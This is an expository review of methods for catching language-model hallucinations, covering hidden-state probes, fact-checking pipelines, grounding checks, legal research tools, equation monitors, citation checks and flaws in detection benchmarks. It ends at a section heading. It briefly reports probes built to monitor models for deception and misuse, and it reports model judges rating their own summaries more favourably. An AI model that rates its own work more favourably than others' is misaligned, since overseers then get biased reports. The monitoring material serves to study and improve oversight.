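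Training required long answers with a label on each entity. Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and added about ten times as many of their own, including requests for biographies, research references and accounts of court cases. They asked models to include as many specific details as possible, which produced many errors. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

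The labels contain many errors. To measure them, the researchers had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known mistakes. The labelling system caught 729 (80.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A person who independently checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. The labelling model also occasionally hallucinated "errors" in sentences that did not exist, so the software discarded any entity it could not find word for word in the answer.

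Labels on entities also create a problem for training a probe on tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but every token in the phrase has the label "hallucinated". Training on those labels alone would penalise the probe for giving "born" a low score. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) × (weighted sum of token errors) + ω × (sum of entity errors)

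Both terms use cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe's score moves away from the label. The first term compares each token's score with its label and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of the rest. The second, the span-max loss, compares the label with only the highest score in each entity. This loss is low for a false entity if at least one token scores high, and for a sound entity only if every token scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts with feedback on every token and gradually learns to concentrate on the most informative one.

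One version is a linear probe that uses the formula above at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The other adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), small trainable components in the earlier layers that can make the hidden states more informative for the probe. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall at a 10% false positive rate in brackets.

| Test questions | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
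|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| MATH (worked problems) | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The probes' advantage over semantic entropy was largest on long answers, which are harder to monitor. The researchers calculated semantic entropy for these by cutting the answer off just before each entity and sampling ten continuations. A biography can continue in several correct ways, which may raise the entropy even when the model can state the facts correctly. The probes need no extra samples. They also did well on the medical and mathematical questions, though their training data included neither type.

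The trivia scores are probably inflated. For that test, Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five, which removed the borderline cases. Linear probes trained only on the short trivia answers also scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

The LoRA version's extra components have the side effect of changing what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding them without a safeguard lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 71% to 63%. A judge model rated the altered model's answers better than the original's only 36% of the time. The researchers largely solved this by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. With a strong penalty, accuracy returned to 71%, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

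### What it costs to act on the warnings

Obeso and colleagues tested the scores in practice by giving models short factual questions from SimpleQA. Whenever any token scored above a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with an admission such as "I don't know". The table shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B at a threshold of 0.5, converted to counts per 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
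|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. Half of the remaining answers were wrong. SimpleQA is a hard test, and the model got most of its questions wrong even without the probe, so the numbers would differ for everyday questions. The results were worse for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about 71% of its right answers and was wrong on 89% of the questions it still answered.

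Obeso and colleagues conclude that the reliability of their method "remains insufficient for production deployment". Their reasons are that even the best probes find only about 70% of hallucinated entities in long text at a 10% false positive rate, and that reducing errors by a useful amount also removes about half of the correct answers.

Part of the shortfall may come from the labels. If the labelling system wrongly marks a true date as false, a probe's correct low score for that date is counted as an error. When the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 of the test answers, the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. Better labels might therefore help, but a gain that small would not make the probes reliable.

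A more complex probe has not helped much either. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear formula with a small neural network trained on the same kind of data. At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact, recall rose only from 69% to 70%. The paper also reports that AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but it lists the same figures for accuracy, a different measure, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

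AUROC also doesn't measure how quickly a warning arrives. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) argues that the important measure for a live detector is the number of tokens that reach the user between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. Obeso and colleagues' main tests score an entity by its highest-scoring token, wherever that token falls. In a fabricated journal reference, it could be the last page number, which appears after the user has seen the title, journal and year.

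### Errors that probes miss

Many false statements contain no false entity. For example, a model may write that a scientist was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The scientist, the academy and the year are real, but the election may have happened in another year or not at all. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and name them as the core limitation of their approach. Their labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase as false, so the probe had some examples to learn from, but most labelled entities were much shorter, with a median length of five tokens.

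Errors that the model learned as facts are a deeper problem, because a hidden state reflects the model's training rather than the world. If the training text repeatedly gave the wrong year for the composer's death, the model may process that year the same way as a correct one. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can find errors caused by missing knowledge but not those caused by false training data or faulty reasoning.

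Tests suggest this weakness is only partial. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues described earlier, probes were somewhat less accurate on errors that the model repeated every time, but they still did much better than semantic entropy. Models can repeat an error for reasons other than false training text, and some of those errors may leave traces in the hidden states. The result on mathematical problems also suggests that a probe can detect some faulty reasoning that it was not trained to detect.

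A probe that predicts hallucinations well may be detecting unfamiliarity rather than falsehood, because training finds whatever pattern best separates the two sets of labels. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models have internal features that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. Their own labelling method may make this problem worse, because it counts an entity as hallucinated if the web search could not confirm it. A probe trained on such labels could flag a true but obscure detail that a specialist might need. Like other detectors, probes can also lose accuracy on material unlike their training data.

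### Running a probe in a live service

A probe that works in a laboratory still has to fit into the software that serves a model to the public. This software processes many users' requests together to save computation, and each request's position in the calculation changes at every step. A monitor that tracks these positions incorrectly could use one user's hidden states to judge another user's answer.

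*Undercurrent*, a tool released in November 2026, tracks these positions and lets operators run a probe in two ways. An inline probe can stop the model mid-answer, and the operator can set a time limit and decide what happens if the probe fails to respond. An asynchronous probe runs without delaying the text, so it can record a problem but not stop it. The tool comes with no trained probes, so operators have to supply their own.

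Developers are also working on probes for their own commercial models, but not necessarily to detect hallucinations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's main family of models, discusses probes as monitors for misuse, deception and high-stakes conversations, and notes that they often work earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text.

Misuse may be easier for a probe to detect than factual error. If a user asks for help with a weapon, the evidence is in the conversation, and the model has to process it to reply. But if the model says a composer died in 1781 when the correct year is 1783, the evidence of the error may be in neither the conversation nor the model.

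### Reading a closed model's text with an open one

All the probes so far need white-box access, so customers of a closed commercial model can't attach one themselves.

One way around this, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment with a second model, is to run the closed model's text through an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models, using each one's probe on text generated by the others. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was used on its own model's text. Much of the signal therefore seems to depend on the text itself and on the information stored in the model that processes it, and less on the internal state of the model that generated it.

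Probes on larger models did better, but every probe did worse when the text came from a larger model. The researchers suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller model reading the text doesn't know and so can't distinguish from invented ones. A customer using a small open model to check one of the leading commercial models could have the same problem.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, May 2026) partly avoids this problem by using a source document. A small open model reads the document, the question and the finished answer. Software then extracts 18 kinds of measurement, mostly from that model's internal computation. The most informative is attention, which shows how strongly the model draws on each part of the document as it processes the answer. A classifier trained on about 72,000 labelled examples, or a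 specialist version trained on a subset of them, turns these measurements into a score.

Singh and colleagues tried seven readers with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries based on documents, the best version of each had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84. An earlier method that needs access to the writing model's internal states scored about 0.73 to 0.75. The smallest reader scored 0.825 and the largest 0.836, so size made little difference. This makes sense if the task is mainly to compare two texts, which requires less knowledge than recalling whether a fact is true.

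On a collection that the researchers had kept out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77. Balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents. Singh and colleagues blame the length of the documents, which averaged about 3,000 characters, whereas they had cut the training documents off at 1,200.

The paper also states that the system works just as well on closed models such as GPT-4, but the evidence is weak. RAGTruth includes GPT-4's answers, and the paper reports a separate score for them. However, the processed data did not record which model wrote each answer, so the researchers created artificial groups of 377 examples. The separate scores therefore can't show how well the system works on GPT-4.

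Two papers by other researchers, both from October 2026, continue this approach. *Grounding Probes* applies a single linear probe to the average hidden state of the answer's tokens, using readers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probe itself takes less than half a millisecond, and running the reader accounts for most of the computation. *External Observers May See More Clearly* tries to find where in the text a hallucination begins and ends, instead of scoring the whole answer.

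Singh and colleagues' system could warn a hospital about a finished answer before the hospital passes it on, but it can't stop a false sentence while the model is writing it. It also tests only whether the answer is faithful to the document, not whether it is true. Most questions typed into a public chatbot come without a document, so the system has nothing to compare the answer with until someone finds a source.

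## Can claims be checked against sources as the answer is written?

Software can also look for a source itself. To check the year of the obscure composer's death, it could search the web and have a language model compare the results with the answer. A reliable page would show that the year was wrong however confident the model was, which is an advantage over uncertainty scores and probes. But searching and reading take time, and a long answer contains many claims.

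### Splitting, searching and judging

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set out the method that many later systems follow, though it was designed for grading models, not for live use. A language model first splits the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "She was born in Graz and died in 1781" becomes two facts. The split matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the paper's tests mixed supported and unsupported information. The software then retrieves passages from a trusted source, which was Wikipedia in the main tests, and a second language model uses the passages to label each fact true or false. The score is the share of facts that the source supports.

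To test the automatic version, the researchers paid people to label the facts in biographies written by three AI systems. For each system, the best variant's score was within two percentage points of the score based on human labels. That is accurate enough to rank models, but a monitor has to judge individual facts correctly, and errors in both directions cancel out in an average. Labelling every fact at random would have given InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from its true score. When ChatGPT acted as the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which a monitor is meant to catch.

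SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, checks facts against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a comparison of summaries by people and by models, describes SAFE's four steps. A language model splits the text into facts, then rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with the person's name. It drops facts irrelevant to the question. Finally, it runs up to five rounds of searches on each remaining fact and judges whether the results support it.

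*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. If that sample is typical, SAFE misjudged about 7% of the facts, plus any that both it and the annotators got wrong. At that 7% rate, it would misjudge about two claims in a 30-claim answer.

### What the checks cost

The table counts the steps SAFE would need for an answer with 30 relevant claims, assuming that one call is enough to split the answer and that a model writes each search query.

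| Step | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrite each claim to stand alone | 30 | 0 |
| Check that each claim is relevant | 30 | 0 |
| Search for evidence, up to five times per claim | up to 150 | up to 150 |
| Judge each claim | 30 | 0 |
| Total | up to 241 | up to 150 |

Simpler pipelines are slow too. VeriScore skips opinions, advice and other statements that no source could confirm, and searches once for each remaining claim. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore took about 100 seconds to check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, using 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls to judge the results. At that rate, 30 claims would take over two minutes.

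Much of the wait comes from doing these steps one after another. Once the software has split the answer into claims, it can check them all at the same time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that checking in parallel cut VeriScore's average time from 235 seconds to 11, and FActScore's from 198 seconds to 11. The amount of work doesn't fall, however, and VeriScore's models still had to process about 334,000 tokens to check one answer.

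Rajendhran and colleagues reduced the work by training a model with 8 billion parameters to extract and judge all the claims in one pass. The system uses whole sentences as search queries, so it can search for evidence before the claims are extracted. It ran 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores for whole answers correlated well with VeriScore's (0.80). It matched VeriScore less closely on individual claims, giving 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 18% a different one, and missing 15%.

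Some developers have built fact-checkers for live use on the web. The browser extension in *Verify as You Go* (2026) takes 8 to 17 seconds per claim, and controversial claims take longer because they often trigger further searches. Most people read a sentence in a few seconds, so a warning after eight seconds would often come too late. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) used a model with only 4 billion parameters and judged 76.4% of the real-world claims in the AVeriTeC dataset correctly.

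It is also unclear what to conclude when a search finds nothing. Min, Krishna and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in answers from Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web. For seven, the annotators had to read a whole Wikipedia page, and often the only evidence against the fact was that the page didn't mention it. Three were labelling errors, and one involved contradictory information within Wikipedia. The method assumes that facts are beyond debate and that sources don't conflict, which is more realistic for a birthplace than for a disputed medical treatment.

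### Checking against documents already supplied

Many commercial systems avoid this search because they already have a source. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A grounding check then tests whether the answer agrees with those documents.

Such checks are useful because models make mistakes even when they are given the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports that five leading models from early 2026 each made at least one error when given the paper itself and asked to write an abstract. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, named the wrong measure of agreement between annotators and counted eight linguistic metrics where the paper has seven.

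HaluGate is a fast grounding check from the developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, their own account of the tool, gives the example of a model that looks up the Eiffel Tower in a database. The database returns the correct construction dates (1887–1889) and a height of 330 metres, but the model writes that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate checks such answers with three small models:

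1. A classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether it calls for facts. Requests for poems, opinions or help with code skip the other stages. This takes about 12 milliseconds.
2. A detector reads the retrieved text, the question and the answer, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. It joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.8 into one passage, such as "500 meters". This takes about 45 milliseconds.
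3. A third model compares each flagged passage with the retrieved text. It drops the flag if the text supports the passage, and otherwise records whether the text contradicts it or simply doesn't mention it. This takes about 18 milliseconds.

A HaluGate check typically takes 76 milliseconds in total, and 99% of checks finish within 162. Long documents take more time. The detector alone takes about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens, but even that is short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM gives as typical for writing an answer. The operator can choose to block a flagged answer, add a warning or only record the problem. Because HaluGate checks complete answers, an operator who wants to block errors can't show users the text as the model writes it.

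HaluGate is less impressive on accuracy, with an F1 of 59% for the detector on its own. According to vLLM, the detector misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. The third model can remove false alarms, but it checks only the passages the detector flagged, so it can't catch hallucinations the detector missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the three stages together.

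Datadog, which sells software-monitoring tools, uses a larger language model as the judge. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge* describes the method, which Biswas and Vernier developed there. The judge lists every point where the answer and the documents seem to disagree, quotes both texts, and labels the point as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can also withdraw a point if the quotes agree. A smaller model then converts the list to a fixed format, and ordinary code makes the final decision. The prompt calls the documents "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer" so that the judge treats the documents as the authority.

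In the company's own tests with GPT-4o as the judge, the method found 82% of the hallucinations in HaluBench, a partly synthetic test set, and 87% of its flags were correct. Its F1 was slightly lower on RAGTruth, whose labels all come from people. Another company's prompt did slightly better on HaluBench with the same model.

Datadog's customers use the flags to assess their applications, contact affected users and make improvements, all after someone has read the false statement. To stop the answer before anyone reads it, they would have to wait for the judge, which takes 2 to 5 seconds with GPT-4, according to vLLM's developers, who are promoting a faster alternative.

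### What a grounding check misses

A grounding check treats the supplied documents as true. Biswas and Vernier state this and call verifying the documents "an independent problem". If a retrieved page wrongly says that the composer died in 1781, the check will pass that year and flag the correct one, 1783.

Outdated sources cause the same problem. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about the standard for judging abortion laws, it described the one from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a real and still valid case that described *Casey* as it stood before it was overruled. A check that only compared the answer with the cited case would have found no error.

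A true statement can look false when the checker doesn't have the document that supports it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* includes a test on news articles that explain scientific papers to general readers. When the checkers could use only the original paper, they rated 69% of the claims in human-written articles as supported, compared with 72% to 75% in model-written ones. The human writers had added accurate background that the papers didn't contain. Once the checkers could also search the web, the human-written articles scored higher.

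HaluGate also can't detect the error if a model gives Einstein's birth year as 1900 and there is no document to check the answer against. It labels the answer "unverified", but it would give the same label to the correct year, 1879.

### The test of legal research tools

Legal research looked like a good use for RAG because publishers already had large, well-maintained databases of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters made similar claims. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, using GPT-4 without retrieval as a comparison.

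The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions according to the results. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

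The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best overall, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either declining to answer or citing no source for its main points.

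Some answers were "misgrounded", meaning they cited a source that didn't support the claim. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), the journal version of the study, illustrates this with an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The link works and the case is real, so only someone who reads it will notice the problem. In another example, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional.

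These error rates describe products from 2024, and later tests have not measured the same thing. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. According to a vendor's press release on Business Wire, the legal tool Alexi answered 80% of the questions accurately, compared with 71% for the lawyers. Vals AI counted an answer as accurate only if it contained no incorrect elements, and about one in five of Alexi's answers failed. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results don't show whether their tools have improved.

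### When a language model is the judge

Most of these systems leave the final decision to a language model, which also makes mistakes. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five leading models from early 2026 compared pairs of summaries for faithfulness to the source. They agreed with the majority of human annotators on 73% to 83% of the pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

The models also favoured their own summaries. When the researchers included each model's ratings of its own work, the human summaries' lead in faithfulness shrank for every model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Its own rating was one of five in the average, so it must have scored its summaries, relative to the human ones, about a point higher than the other four judges did on average.

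A model is therefore a poor judge of its own answers. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) cites earlier studies in which asking models to reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback failed to improve their accuracy or even reduced it. Using a different model as the judge should help, since Tan and colleagues found that other models seldom share the errors that one model consistently repeats. But it can't remove the problem entirely, because models learn from much of the same text and may have picked up the same misconceptions.

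Small models trained as judges take less computation to run. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a set of detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that score every token of a finished answer without writing out any reasoning. To train them, the researchers had four other models mark errors in solutions to mathematics problems and gave more weight to the more accurate models. This worked better than using only the best model's labels, which suggests that different models detect different errors.

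On a standard mathematics test, training raised the smallest detector's F1 on flawed solutions from 10 to 64. The much larger QwQ-32B scored 55, GPT-4.1 scored 47, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 71. But the smallest detector raised more false alarms than GPT-4.1, flagging about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions compared with about 1%.

The same training worked less well for other kinds of text. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 65 on mathematics written by GPT-4o-mini, the model used to produce its training examples, but 41 on mathematics written by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 22 on one set of Gemini's programming answers. Adding code to the training data raised that programming score to 68. Other models produced the reference labels for these tests (GPT-5 and o3 for mathematics, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for programming), so any error that both models in a pair missed would be counted as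 correct text.

### Where exact checks work

A monitor can check a claim without a document or a judge when software can calculate the right answer. For example, if a model writes that (x + 3)² = x² + 9, software can set x to 1 and get 16 on the left and 10 on the right, which shows that the equation is wrong.

Elimelech and colleagues built a monitor that checks equations while the model is writing. It tests each completed equation, except those that only define a symbol or set a condition to solve, by trying several values on both sides. This takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If the sides differ, the monitor stops the model, deletes anything written after the error and adds a note worded as if the model had written it, such as "Wait, the line above is not correct", with the two conflicting values. The model then continues from there. The monitor can intervene up to three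 times per problem.

The researchers tested the monitor on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Correct without the monitor | Correct with the monitor | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Answers became only 6% to 7% longer, and each correction discarded very little text. This monitor catches an error within a few tokens and lets the model try to fix it, which none of the search-based systems can do. But it checks each equation on its own. If the model misreads the problem or chooses the wrong method, every equation may be correct and the answer still wrong. It also can't check reasoning written in words.

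Other formal languages allow similar checks. Elimelech and colleagues describe PICARD, which blocks invalid tokens while a model writes a database query, and Monitor-Guided Decoding, which does something similar for code. These tools make the output follow the rules of the language, but a valid query can still retrieve the wrong data. Running the finished code on test cases catches more errors, but only in situations the tests cover. A proof checker is stricter because it verifies every step of a mathematical proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question.

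Citations seem just as easy to check, because a reference either exists or doesn't. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that an audit found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Kim and colleagues used a collection of real and false references to test ways of catching fabricated ones. The table shows some of their results.

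| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based tool | 82% | 5% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% |

Looking up the DOI misses most false references, partly because a fabricated reference can include a real DOI that belongs to another paper. Searching several databases finds more false references, but no database covers every paper. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, even if the paper was listed elsewhere. When working from memory, it also had trouble with papers published after its training, and wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025.

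The two-stage method in the last row avoids most of these false alarms. Kim and colleagues treat its score as an upper limit because they developed the first stage alongside the test. If 2% of references were false, about two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong. Like the other methods, it checks only whether the reference is accurate, so it would accept a correct citation of *Miranda v. Arizona* as a source on same-sex marriage.

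None of these studies measured how much ordinary use exact checks could cover. The closest figure is vLLM's estimate that about 35% of queries in production don't ask for facts. The other 65% would include questions about history, health and current events, most of which no calculation can settle. Even in mathematics, Qwen3-30B still got 32% of its answers wrong with the equation monitor running.

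## Do detectors work outside the tests they were built on?

Researchers usually test a detector on a fixed collection of prompts and answers. They label each answer as sound or hallucinated, have the detector score it, and calculate the AUROC from the scores and labels. If the detector needs training, they train it on most of the collection and test it on the rest.

A high AUROC from such a test can mislead readers about how well a detector would monitor live conversations. The prompt may contain text that reveals the label, some of the labels may be wrong, or the test answers may be so similar to the training answers that the detector does well by recognising quirks of the dataset.

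### Answers that leak into the prompt

HaluEval, a widely used test set, pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) points out that the prompts in such tests contain both answers. A detector that reads the model's hidden states may therefore be picking up differences between the two texts instead of signs that the model is unsure.

A baseline that uses no information from inside a model reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. Nobody could use it as a monitor, because it needs the reference answer. But when a model's prompt contains both answers, a probe on the model's hidden states can use the same information.

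Hussain and Kantarcioglu saw this happen with their own probe, DRIFT, which measures how hidden states differ between four of the upper layers. It is unrelated to the detector of the same name by Bhatnagar and colleagues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when they repeated the test with answers the model had written itself.

Four of the six collections in the study have this flaw. The other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, do not put the reference answer in the prompt. HaluBench has questions from several fields, and RAGTruth's answers draw on supplied documents. The table shows some of the AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran all 22 methods.

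| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity baseline | 0.98 | 0.77 | not run |
| DRIFT (layer differences) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Of the 21 methods that could run on HaluBench, 13 scored below 0.70. Two probes trained on labelled answers, SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) and DRIFT, did much better. Both averaged 0.88 across 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

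However, HaluBench may be a less reliable test than the paper suggests, because part of it is synthetic and its false answers may also differ from the true ones in wording. A diagram in the paper puts the text baseline at about 0.50 on this collection, but the results table gives 0.77, and the paper uses the higher figure to calculate DRIFT's lead. If the wording does differ, the probes' real advantage is closer to 0.14 than to 0.41.

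On RAGTruth, 19 of the 21 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is about the level of guessing. These include the two probes that did well on HaluBench. The paper states that every method fell in this range, but its table shows two exceptions. The PRISM probe scored 0.39, and a method that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten answers scored 0.78. The paper doesn't explain the 0.78, which would be by far the best result.

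### Labels that are wrong

Many studies label short answers automatically by their word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers often count answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinated.

Suppose the reference answer is "1783" and a model writes "He died in the winter of 1783". Only one of the seven words matches, so the word-overlap score is 0.25 and the correct answer gets the label "hallucinated". If the reference is "He died in 1783" and the model writes "He died in 1781", three of the four words match, so the score is 0.75 and the false answer passes as correct.

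Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested six detectors twice on the same answers, first using labels from ROUGE-L and then using labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the meaning matched the reference. The table shows AUROC for four of the detectors on real Google questions answered by Mistral 7B. EigenScore and eRank both measure how varied the model's hidden states are.

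| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Better labels also changed the ranking of the six detectors, moving semantic entropy from fourth to first. Perplexity's score fell by 31%, which the paper reports as 45.9% because it divides the fall by the lower score instead of the original. The effect also depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, perplexity's score rose from 0.73 to 0.79 under the GPT-4o-mini labels.

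Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's answers to find out which labels were more accurate. The assessors agreed with 40% of the "hallucinated" labels from ROUGE-L, compared with 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary answers.

Detectors that respond to length also score well when labels are based on word overlap, because ROUGE-L tends to mark wordy answers as hallucinated even when they are right, as in the 1783 example. Janiak and colleagues found that simple statistics about answer length rivalled or beat more complex detectors such as semantic entropy. Showing the models five examples of concise answers narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels, probably because the models' answers then looked more like the references.

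Human labels have errors too. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked hallucinated passages. GPT-5-mini, prompted to find unsupported passages, missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked by people. GPT-5.4 then sorted these misses by cause and attributed 64% of them to human labelling errors, which would make about 16% of all the human marks wrong. This estimate is rough because nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications by hand, and it was judging between human labels and those of another OpenAI model.

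### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Even with perfect labels and clean prompts, a detector can fail when it is used on data that differs from the data it was built on. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

A detector trained on RAGTruth can learn a misleading pattern from the data. The dataset covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising articles and turning structured data into prose. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that hallucination rates differ widely between these tasks. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts Llama 2 7B wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

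The researchers therefore wrote a classifier that labels every text based on structured data as hallucinated and all other texts as sound. It had an AUROC of 0.71 even though it ignored the content of the texts. SAPLMA scored 0.70. ReDeEP, a more complex detector that compares how much a model relies on the supplied document and on its stored knowledge, scored 0.73 to 0.75.

Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored much lower, at 0.64 for answers, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for texts based on structured data. The combined score can exceed all three because AUROC compares hallucinated texts with sound ones, and in the combined collection the two texts often come from different tasks. A detector can then often rank them correctly just by recognising the task. Structured data are easy to recognise because their format is distinctive, and a simple probe identified those prompts without error.

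Dubanowska and colleagues then took five detectors that they had trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. The detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. They did nearly as badly when moved between tasks within RAGTruth, scoring between 0.45 and 0.65. ReDeEP doesn't need training in the usual sense, but someone must choose its settings. On a third collection, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with those chosen for RAGTruth.

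Hussain and Kantarcioglu got similar results when they trained DRIFT on each of their six collections and tested it on the other five. It scored between 0.31 and 0.60 in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was a probe trained on HaluEval, which scored 0.73 on HaluBench. This may be another sign that the two collections share cues in their wording.

### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

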